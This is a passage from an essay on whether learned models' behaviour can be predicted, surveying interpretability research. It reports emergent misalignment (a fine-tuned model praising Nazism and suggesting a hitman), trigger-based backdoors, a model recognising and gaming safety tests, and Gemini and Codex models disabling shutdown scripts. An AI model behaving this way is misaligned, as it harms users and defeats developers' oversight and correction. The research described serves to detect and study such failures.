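If *s* is greater than 2/*η*, the number in brackets is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. In experiments that use all the training data at every step, the sharpness climbs to about 2/*η* and stays there, although we might expect training to avoid this region or diverge. With a step size of 0.02, an engineer can therefore predict before training that the sharpness will level off near 100.

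Researchers have also learned how to rescale a network's settings as it gets wider, so that the best step size for a small network is close to the best for a large one. This saves a lot of expensive trial and error. Different networks also often turn out alike. Some image generators with different designs produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise, so a person could predict one generator's picture by running another. This technically fits the definition of prediction, but it would be odd to say that the person understood either generator.

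These results show that people can forecast a large network's loss and choose its step size without running it. They are compatible with step 4 of Park's argument, which is about detailed behaviour, and we learn much less from them about the behaviour that worries him. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They compare it to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. A formula for the loss would not have led anyone to expect what happened when researchers taught a model to write bad code.

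### Bad code and bad behaviour

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment about it. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave vicious answers to questions unrelated to code. These included a claim that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and a suggestion that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman.

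On eight selected questions, 20% of the answers were misaligned (they clashed badly with human values), compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. On a larger set of questions, however, GPT-4o's rate was 5.9%, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). GPT-4o itself rated each answer from 0 to 100. According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, scores below 30 counted as misaligned, and the researchers left out incoherent answers.

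Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. This suggests that the model learned from the apparent intention behind the code, not just the code itself. The researchers also told an ordinary copy of GPT-4o to be evil and had it produce number sequences, which contained many 666s and 911s. Training GPT-4o on these sequences, without the instruction, made it misbehave too.

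Before announcing the results, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible findings that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, who supervised the project, said these researchers found the real ones highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* also mentions a pre-registered survey, meaning one whose design was recorded in advance, in which experts failed to predict the result. After the announcement, many people online said it was obvious. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary from that time, quotes several of these reactions and doubts that most of them describe what people had expected. That doubt seems reasonable, given how people misremembered their forecasts about Nixon's trip to China.

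The survey is decent evidence that specialists lacked a theory that would have predicted the effect, but it doesn't show that the effect was unpredictable. Once the effect was known, some predictions about it were good. The commentary quotes one person who expected it to be stronger in more capable models, as it later was in GPT-4.1. It also reports that Claude 3.7, a language model, gave an 85% chance that the effect would occur in a base model, which has had no training to be a helpful assistant. Betley and colleagues later found that it does.

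Other researchers have since found patterns in when the misbehaviour appears. Betley and colleagues found that it was stronger when a question resembled the training examples, for instance when it asked for the answer as Python code. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reduced the misbehaviour by an average of 52.5% by changing the format of training examples but not their content, such as by turning bad medical advice into code. Anyone can check the format of a dataset without looking inside a model.

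Li and colleagues based their most detailed predictions on the model's internal activations. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the original model's activations on 822 test prompts and on the training prompts, then measured how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt. The closer it was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. When they sorted the prompts by distance into small groups, the average rank correlation over 12 combinations of model and dataset was −0.73, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with better behaviour. This is impressive, but they reported the layer of each network that gave the best correlation, which they could choose only after seeing the answers, whereas someone making a real forecast would have to choose the layer beforehand.

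Researchers can also easily find a regularity that isn't there. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on risky financial advice, and it became misaligned as expected. After only 40 examples of safe advice it seemed to recover, and it stayed well-behaved even when they resumed training it on the risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the apparent immunity disappeared when they made the lengths similar.

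### What a clean test can't rule out

Betley and colleagues nearly missed the effect. They were studying whether models can describe their own behaviour when the model trained on insecure code rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100. To check whether it was misaligned, they asked it for a napalm recipe, and it refused. The test was sensible, but its result alone would have suggested that the model was aligned. Quanta Magazine reports that they found the problem by asking harmless questions, such as what to do when bored.

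Even a very large number of tests leaves some risk. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* randomly chosen ones is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* = 0.03% of conversations, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in 10,000 test conversations is about 5%. So after 10,000 clean tests, we can be reasonably confident only that the rate is below 0.03%. A model that has ten million conversations a day could still misbehave in 3,000 of them.

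That calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of how people will use the model. Betley and colleagues also trained models that misbehaved only when a message contained a trigger, such as a certain word. If the trigger is a meaningless string of six letters, there are about 309 million possibilities, and a tester who doesn't know which one to try will almost certainly see no misbehaviour. Testers can also miss conditions that nobody planned. Park's example is a world in which someone has broken RSA, a common form of encryption. To test how a model would behave there, testers would first have to be able to break RSA themselves. Barez and colleagues add that safety measures based on behaviour don't reliably catch a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and a model may also recognise that it is being tested.

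Like LOOK-UP and EQUATION, two networks can do about equally well on familiar inputs and work in quite different ways. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, add that training might even favour a solution, or setting of the parameters, that its designers didn't intend. In a theory they draw on, singular learning theory, each solution has a cost of roughly

*nℓ* + *λ* ln *n*

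where *n* is the number of training examples, *ℓ* is the solution's average error on them and *λ* measures its complexity. The solution with the lowest cost is the most probable. Suppose the intended solution has an average error that is lower by 0.01 but a complexity that is higher by 10. With 1,000 examples, the simpler solution costs 10 more for its errors but 69 less for its complexity, so it wins. With 10,000 examples, it costs 100 more for its errors and only 92 less for its complexity, so the intended solution wins. The theory describes an idealised kind of statistical inference, and ordinary training needn't choose the most probable solution. But it shows that even flawless training data may not be enough, and a difference of 0.01 in the average error would be easy to overlook.

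All this makes prediction a harder criterion to apply to learned models than to tides. A tide table that has worked for years will probably work next year, because the moon's orbit will stay much the same and the harbour will change slowly. People constantly use language models in new situations, and the cases that matter most for safety may be ones that nobody has tried. Past test scores support a prediction that a model won't misbehave in such a case only if the person making it has some reason to think that the case is like those already tested.

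She could get such a reason from a theory of how training shapes behaviour, but that theory doesn't exist yet in the form she needs. She could also try to find out what the model is computing. Erik gave this answer when Park recommended safer experiments instead of interpretability. He asked how anyone could tell by experiment that a model was deceptive without giving it a chance to carry out the deception. He described a plan to look inside the model for a computation that checks whether it is still in training, then change that computation's output to see what the model does. He thought the plan was optimistic, but among the more plausible ones he could describe in that much detail.

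## What taking learned models apart has made predictable

Erik's plan for catching a deceptive model depends on finding a particular computation inside it. This should be much easier than finding one in a brain, because researchers have complete access to the model. If they take it apart and still can't predict what it will do, inadequate instruments can't be the reason.

### Choosing the parts

Anyone taking a learned model apart first has to decide what the parts are. Single neurons are a poor choice because many of them respond to unrelated things. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) calls such neurons polysemantic.

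Researchers therefore often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations *x* as a sum of features:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a direction in the space of activations, and each *f* measures how active that feature is. There can be millions of features, but training penalises large values of *f*, so only a few features are active for any one input. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers could extract features this way from models with billions of parameters.

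The researcher chooses the number of features. If she asks for more, a feature for punctuation might split into one for commas and one for full stops. Williams and colleagues point out that nobody has a principled way to choose between these decompositions. They would judge each by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

Researchers test a proposed circuit in two ways. They ablate the rest of the model to see whether the circuit can reproduce the behaviour by itself, and they ablate the circuit to see whether the behaviour disappears.

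In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model continues with "Mary". They traced this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are components that move information from one word to another. Some heads detect that John appears twice, others use this to steer the model away from John, and a last group copies the remaining name. These 26 heads alone preserved 87% of the difference between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John".

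The circuit also made it possible to predict a mistake. If the model avoids names that appear twice, mentioning Mary a second time should cause errors. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%.

### Addition on a circle

The best-known complete example is a network that does modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112. When the total is 113 or more, the correct answer is the total minus 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

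They concluded that the network uses waves with a frequency of *w* = 2π*k*/113, where *k* is a whole number, and adds *a* and *b* as follows:

1. It turns *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which give a position on a circle, and does the same for *b*.
2. It combines these to find the position of the sum, using the identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
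3. For each possible answer *c*, it calculates cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which equals 1 when *c* is correct.
4. It does this for five values of *k*, adds up the results and chooses the *c* with the highest total.

The network doesn't need to subtract 113, because 113 steps make a whole number of turns, so 150 and 37 are the same point on the circle. One circle would be enough in principle, but *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that answers close to the right one would score almost as well. With *k* = 1, an answer off by one scores 0.998 instead of 1. The network used *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five waves count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

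This account passes both tests for a circuit. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's output, its error rose considerably. When they kept only the five, the error fell by 70%. They also found ten directions in the neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing these directions made the network do worse than random guessing, and keeping only them halved the error.

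This analysis is more useful for predicting how the network learns than for predicting the finished network's answers, which anyone who can add can predict without it. Early in training, the network memorised its examples and got most other sums wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly became almost perfect on sums it had never seen. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump grokking.

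Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network could do at each stage of training using only the five frequencies that the finished network relies on. This score began to improve well before the jump in test results, so the network had been building the circuit gradually while those results stayed poor. But they couldn't predict when the jump would come, and they knew which five frequencies to track only because they had already studied the finished network.

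### Clocks and pizzas

A similar network may not work in the same way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the method above the Clock, and trained networks to add numbers modulo 59. Some of them had a simplified form of attention that gives every input the same weight. These networks seemed to average the two positions on the circle, which gives a point inside it:

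½(cos *wa* + cos *wb*) = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)

The same holds for the sines. The direction of this midpoint depends on the sum, but its distance from the centre depends on the difference between *a* and *b*. Zhong and colleagues called this method the Pizza, because the network can find the answer from the slice that contains the midpoint. Its score for each answer is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

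The Clock formula lacks the first factor. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in a simplified network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

The Pizza also has a distinctive weakness when *a* and *b* are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is near the centre, where all the slices meet. With only one circle, the simplified network got 33% of sums right, and it failed completely at particular differences between *a* and *b*. With three circles it got 91% right, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others.

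In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined some of the same trained networks and concluded that the Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm. They grouped the neurons by frequency. In both kinds of network, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to each group, and the points filled a disc. Zhong and colleagues had expected a disc only in the Pizza networks.

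*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already argued that the different networks all approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 14 is the only whole number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. Similarly, each frequency narrows down the sum, and several together determine it. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that a recurrent network trained on the same task also relies on a few frequencies.

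The researchers agree that these networks use circles and a handful of frequencies, but they have disagreed about how a single-layer network combines them. Addition is also a convenient case because mathematicians already knew the identities the researchers found. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) warns that some other modular operations have no such formula to look for.

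### Proofs that shorten with understanding

A good explanation of a network should help us predict how it behaves on inputs nobody has tested. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this with 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. Each has one attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one lower, so a 50 gets about 41 times the weight of a 47. The head then copies the number with the most weight.

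The researchers used this account to prove that a model's accuracy must be at least a certain figure. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations a computer needs to check it:

| What the proof relies on | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Analysing the model's three internal paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
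| Using the full account of the attention head | 2 million | 70.2% |

The first proof simply runs the model, so it isn't a prediction. The second needs about four million times less work because if one of these models is right on certain simple inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the inputs that combine them. The third saves more work by ignoring details that the explanation treats as unimportant. When the researchers left out a technique that uses the fact that some quantities barely vary, the guarantee fell from 70% to 35%.

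They also compared different models using the same type of proof. The guarantee tended to be stronger for models that the simple account of attention fitted better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs as a way to score any mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity. Compact proofs resemble the two-part code, in which a good model must be short and leave little unexplained.

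The weak guarantees come mostly from small errors that nobody can explain. Suppose a calculation contains ten errors, each either +1 or −1. If they are independent, their total will typically be about 3 in size, but a proof has to allow for 10 unless we know why the errors can't all have the same sign. In a network with many layers, these worst cases multiply. For the attention calculation, Gross and colleagues found that the worst-case error could be orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made some guarantees useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel. If so, a person could understand everything in the network that has a simple description and still be unable to prove much about the whole.

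### Estimates that beat sampling

One way around this is to ask for a good estimate instead of a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes the research group's goal, adopted in 2025, of learning more about a network's outputs than we could by running it on random inputs. Sampling is hard to beat because it works on any network. Its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

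The group's first success was with networks that have random weights and many neurons in each layer. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that follows statistics such as averages and spreads from one layer to the next, without ever running the network. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain neural network without attention.) For example, if a neuron's input follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation *σ*, and the neuron replaces negative values with zero, its average output is *σ*/√(2π), or about 0.4*σ*. In a wide layer the inputs are close to a bell curve because each is the sum of many small contributions, and the method can correct for the remaining difference.

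For the same amount of computing, these estimates are more accurate than sampling when the network is wide enough. They can also help with rare outputs. With 10,000 random inputs, there is only about a 1% chance of seeing an output that occurs once in a million, but the new method sometimes estimated probabilities this small to within 30%. Safety testers need such estimates because 10,000 tests without a failure can't rule out a rare one.

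The networks in these experiments hadn't learned anything, however. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) leaves open whether the approach can match sampling on very deep or narrow networks, and describes trained networks as a key challenge. To find the structure that training has created, the method would probably need access to the whole course of training. *Low probability estimation* explains the group's conjecture that a method using a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. A proof would strongly support reduction as a route to prediction, but the evidence so far comes from networks with no learned structure to understand.

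### Attribution graphs

Researchers have achieved less with large language models. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They trained a substitute for part of the model, with 30 million features in place of its neurons, and used it to draw attribution graphs. Each graph shows which features were active for one prompt and how much they contributed to each other and to the output.

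When the model was prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The researchers then replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model output "Sacramento". A person could have predicted this from the graph alone.

The graphs also revealed things that the model's own explanations didn't. When Haiku added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the answer, while another worked out that a 6 and a 9 give a last digit of 5. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in unexpected places, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the model could find the date by adding 36 to 1959.

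But the researchers got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those, the graphs left out part of the calculation and didn't show why the attention heads attended where they did. The published examples are mostly successes, so someone who draws a graph for a new prompt will probably be disappointed.

A 2026 paper by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, explained part of what attention does in one task. When a text has lines of a fixed width, the model has to predict whether the next word will fit. Some attention heads help measure how far along the line the model is by attending to the last line break. The researchers noticed that these heads also attended to "@@", a marker used in records of changes to computer code. They reasoned that putting it in ordinary text might disrupt this measurement, and it did. People testing the model only from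 outside would have had little reason to try this.

### Networks built to come apart

Another approach is to train models that are easier to take apart. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described small language models trained with nearly all their weights forced to zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They trained the models on Python code and looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of several simple tasks. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models of similar ability.

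One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in an early layer detect the opening mark and whether it is single or double, and an attention head later copies this information to the end. In another task, the model had to decide how many square brackets were needed to close a list. It did this partly by averaging over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did.

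These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way soon. The results still suggest that part of the difficulty of understanding ordinary models comes from how training packs computations together, and that the tasks may be fairly simple.

### Where the parts mislead

More than one circuit can pass the same tests. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied a tiny network that computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. They could interpret each circuit as a set of logical operations in an average of 536 ways, which gave more than 45,000 explanations.

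This is an extreme case, because the task has only four inputs and many explanations will fit four results. Harder tasks should rule out more of them. Williams and colleagues would also say that we can keep several decompositions and use whichever suits our purpose. That is reasonable when the explanations agree about what will happen next. If they disagree about a new input or an intervention, at most one is right, and the tests we have done won't show which.

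Finding a part of a model doesn't always help researchers change it. Researchers use causal tracing to look for where a model stores a fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. They scramble the words "Eiffel Tower" so that the model gets the answer wrong, then restore its original activations one place at a time. If restoring one place brings back "Paris", the fact seems to be stored there.

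In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that these locations hardly predicted where researchers could most successfully edit a fact. Once they accounted for which layer was edited, the tracing results explained at most about 3% more of the variation in success. An edit to one layer may be able to override a fact that the model stores in another. Tracing could then be right about the location and still be a poor guide to what an intervention will do, which by Woodward's standard is a serious defect in an explanation.

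Ablation has the opposite problem, because a part can matter even if removing it changes little. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence, the model's preference for "Mary" fell by only 5%, because other heads that had done little until then took over. Researchers call this self-repair. That ablation alone would suggest that the original heads were almost irrelevant. Neuroscience has a similar difficulty when a live brain compensates for a biased decoder.

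### Signs without causes

Researchers can sometimes predict a model's behaviour well from a part of it that doesn't cause that behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. A model could classify every training example correctly either by checking that there were as many closing brackets as opening ones, or by checking that the brackets nested properly, so that none closed before it opened. The two rules disagree about a string such as ")(", which has equal numbers of each bracket but in the wrong order.

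All the models learned to classify familiar strings almost perfectly, but they differed from one another on new ones. The researchers found that, on familiar strings, some attention heads picked out the places where too many brackets had closed. Models with these heads usually followed the nesting rule on new strings, so looking inside the models distinguished ones that had nearly the same test scores.

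They then replaced all the models' attention patterns with uniform attention. This weakened the nesting rule in models with one type of bracket-tracking head, as we would expect, but strengthened it in models with another type. The second type was a good predictor of whether a model would follow the rule, even though it made the rule work less well.

Li and colleagues think that interpretability research should value predictions like these whether or not the parts cause the behaviour. The predictions are useful, but Li and colleagues discovered what the heads indicated by comparing hundreds of models, and they already knew which two rules to look for. Developers of a large language model don't have hundreds of copies that generalise in different ways, and a sign that worked before may stop working if they change the training. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) expresses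 the hope that full understanding would allow predictions about unfamiliar inputs, but says that detecting failures to generalise is still a significant challenge.

The experiment is also a reason to distrust ablations tested on familiar inputs. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often had large effects on the new strings. A model may have backup circuits that work well enough in ordinary cases but fail in unusual ones.

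### The organisation of the whole

Someone could collect hundreds of circuits and still not know how they fit together. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) make a related complaint about methods that explain one output at a time, such as saliency maps. They call this a divide-and-conquer strategy and argue that its unconnected results don't add up to an account of how the system works or what it will do in a new situation.

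One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the label shows what mattered but not why. Researchers found that some of CLIP's neurons respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding makes the mistake easy to explain, and it lets us expect the same trick to work with other objects.

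Kästner and Crook think mechanistic interpretability is the remedy, provided that researchers combine their methods and test how the parts work together. They admire a study of how the image model InceptionV1 detects curves. The researchers traced a circuit of about 50,000 parameters through five layers, in which edge detectors feed into line detectors, which feed into curve detectors. One of them then followed this description to set the weights of a new network by hand, and the new network responded to images much as the original did. Rebuilding a circuit is a harder test than ablation, because someone who has misunderstood how the parts fit together would probably fail to rebuild them.

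But Kästner and Crook's complaint also applies to much of the research they recommend. The curve circuit is a small piece of InceptionV1, and an attribution graph covers a single prompt. Nobody has an account of a large language model as complete as the one students learn for a processor.

Neural networks may not be as nearly decomposable as the systems Simon described. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) tried to split classifiers into smaller components and checked whether the components together still gave the same answers. They focused on borderline inputs, where a small change could alter the label, because a split can preserve overall accuracy while changing the labels of many such inputs. Language models mostly passed, but image models often failed. Kästner and Crook reply to such worries that decomposability is a matter of degree, and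 that researchers can find out how far networks can be decomposed only by trying.

They also accept that even a very good account of a model's organisation won't predict everything the model does in use. Part of the explanation will lie in what people ask it and what they do with its answers, just as the difference between Donkey Kong and Pitfall lay outside the chip.

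## How success in interpretability should be judged

The circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" let researchers predict a mistake, but it covers only one type of sentence in a small, old model. People who agree on both points can still disagree about whether finding the circuit was a success, because they want different things from interpretability. In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI published opposing views on this four days apart.

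### Proxy tasks

In 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Its leader, Neel Nanda, had earlier worked out how a small transformer adds numbers on a circle. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that they were disappointed by the progress of such work, including their own. They now want to help the world prepare for AI that matches people's general abilities. They can't test methods on systems that don't exist yet, so they choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models. A proxy task is good if success at it would make them more confident of reaching the real goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as reading a model's written reasoning, and use complicated ones only if those fail.

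Their main example comes from another company. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic weakened the activity associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. They used a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour, and derived it from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite all the work researchers had put into them.

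So a very partial understanding of the model was enough to show the 0% was misleading. The 8% is harder to interpret. The direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour. If so, the intervention could have caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. The DeepMind team mentions this possibility but doubts it. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it behave worse, so what a model says about being tested is a poor guide to whether an intervention has worked. We can't treat 8% as a forecast of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

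One of the team's own investigations didn't require looking inside the model. The researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro that they would shut it down before it finished a series of maths problems, and sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority over everything, it always complied. This explanation is decent by Woodward's standard, since it identifies something the behaviour depended on and correctly predicts the effect of changing it. It may not apply to other models, because some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even after the same clarification.

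### Sparse autoencoders put to use

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They judged each one by how accurately it reconstructed a layer's activations and how few features it needed to do so. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody knew how valuable a slightly smaller error was. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that he didn't learn much in the first half of 2024, and learned more once the team began to ask what people could do with the features.

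For example, the team had expected probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect something from a model's activations, to cope better with unfamiliar inputs if they relied on a few interpretable features. Mostly they didn't. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. Another group found that sparse autoencoders helped to detect personal information in text, but they did worse than the alternative when all the text was in English.

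They were more useful when researchers didn't know what to look for. Two researchers studying why models make things up came across features that seemed to be active only for names the model knew facts about. By changing the activity of these features, they could make the model invent answers when it would otherwise have admitted ignorance, or say "I don't know" to easy questions.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues also tested these tools by training a language model to have a hidden goal and asking four teams, who didn't know the goal, to find it. Three teams found it, and sparse autoencoders were among the tools that worked. The fourth team had no access to the model's parameters or training data. The exercise is one of the best proxy tasks so far, because it tests whether people can discover something true about a model that its makers already know. But the successful teams could search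 a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* compares some of the solutions to a fancy text search. If a model developed a bad goal by accident, its training data might not contain such documents.

These results are good evidence that reconstruction error is a poor measure of progress. They are weaker evidence on whether full understanding is worth pursuing, since nobody thinks a list of features amounts to full understanding.

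### The debugger

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the more ambitious goal. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares two ways of finding a fault in a program. A programmer can add commands that print a few values, run the program, and guess what went wrong. She may have to do this many times, because she learns very little from each run. Or she can use a debugger to stop the program and inspect everything in it, and she may immediately notice that several of her assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks fully understanding a model would help in the same way when two hypotheses about it predict the same outward behaviour, for example when it might be scheming against its developers.

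His other argument is about future models, which may be very different from current ones. A program that was fixed by changing settings at random until it worked may break again at any time. Developers who know why a safety method works have a better idea of which changes would break it.

Gao agrees with the DeepMind team that researchers need regular feedback, but he thinks that measures of understanding can provide it. Researchers can replace a feature's real activations with ones predicted from a person's explanation of when the feature will be active, then check whether the model gets worse. They can also disable everything outside a circuit and check whether the circuit still works. Existing methods score zero on the strictest tests devised so far, so researchers use weaker tests and try to make them stricter.

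He uses the "Mary" circuit to show how far the field has come. Its 26 attention heads have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in all. In the sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of similar complexity. Gao and colleagues also used a harder test, in which they disabled a part by replacing its activations with their average over all kinds of training text. An average over sentences like the one about Mary would have preserved what those sentences have in common, which might have helped the circuit. A still stricter test replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should make no difference if the explanation is right.

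The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because Gao and colleagues trained new models to be easy to interpret, whereas GPT-2 small was an existing model. Gao acknowledges this but guesses that they could extend the method to existing models. The ambitious side also measures progress by how simple the circuits are, so someone who doubts that simple circuits are useful has no reason to be impressed.

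### What full understanding would enable

A commenter on Gao's post asked what full understanding was supposed to make possible, and rejected several answers:

1. Perhaps a person would be able to answer any question about the model. But the model contains a huge amount of detail about the world, and no person could hold it all in mind.
2. Perhaps she could look up the details she needed for each question. But to be certain of her answer, she would have to know that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidated it, so she would still need to account for all the detail.
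3. Perhaps her answers only have to be much more reliable than those from simpler methods. But self-repair makes this hard to achieve in practice, and if this is all that researchers want, it is unclear why they should call their goal ambitious.

The second step seems too strong. An engineer can be sure that a bridge will hold without knowing the position of every atom in it, because a well-tested theory of materials gives her good reason to think that most of the details don't matter. But nobody has such a theory for neural networks. The third step is more persuasive. If full understanding means less than knowing everything, its supporters have to say how much less.

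Another commenter came closest to an answer. Many simple methods find a sign of bad behaviour and then select or train models that don't show it, which also rewards models that hide the sign. Someone who understood the cause of the behaviour could correct that cause, using a method that might be harder for a model to evade. The commenter thought this might take ten years and a lot of help from AI systems. This explains what the extra understanding would be for, but the advantage is still hypothetical.

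Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise that the ambitious project depends on an assumption they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms that let neural networks generalise. They consider it a conjecture, and think mechanistic interpretability is hopeless if it is false. The networks that do modular addition support it, but mathematicians already understood what those networks do. The DeepMind team suspects that a large model has some clear structure that explains the main features of its behaviour, along with many messy rules of thumb that also improve its performance. If so, people might understand the clear structure very well but never understand the rest.

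Many people might also share the work. The tides are too complicated for one person to remember every harbour's constants, but a community can keep and use them all. A mathematician who read Gao's post raised a difficulty with doing this for neural networks, which is that each small region of possible inputs might have a good explanation even if no single explanation covers them all. A collection of local explanations would be fine for forecasting familiar cases, but less reassuring to someone who wanted to know that no dangerous region was missing.

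### Explanatory virtues

Whichever goal researchers choose, they sometimes have to decide between competing explanations of the same model. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn operations such as combining two shuffles into one. A year later, Dashiell Stander and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, and a third group then argued that both accounts were incomplete. *Evaluating Explanations*, also by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, uses this dispute to argue that the field needs explicit standards. They draw on several philosophical traditions to list virtues that tend to go with truth, and recommend preferring explanations that have them.

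One of these virtues is accuracy, the probability *P*(*x*|*E*) that an explanation *E* gives to the observations *x*. Another is co-explanation, which measures how much better *E* accounts for several observations together than one at a time. For two observations it is

log₂ [*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂|*E*) / (*P*(*x*₁|*E*) × *P*(*x*₂|*E*))]

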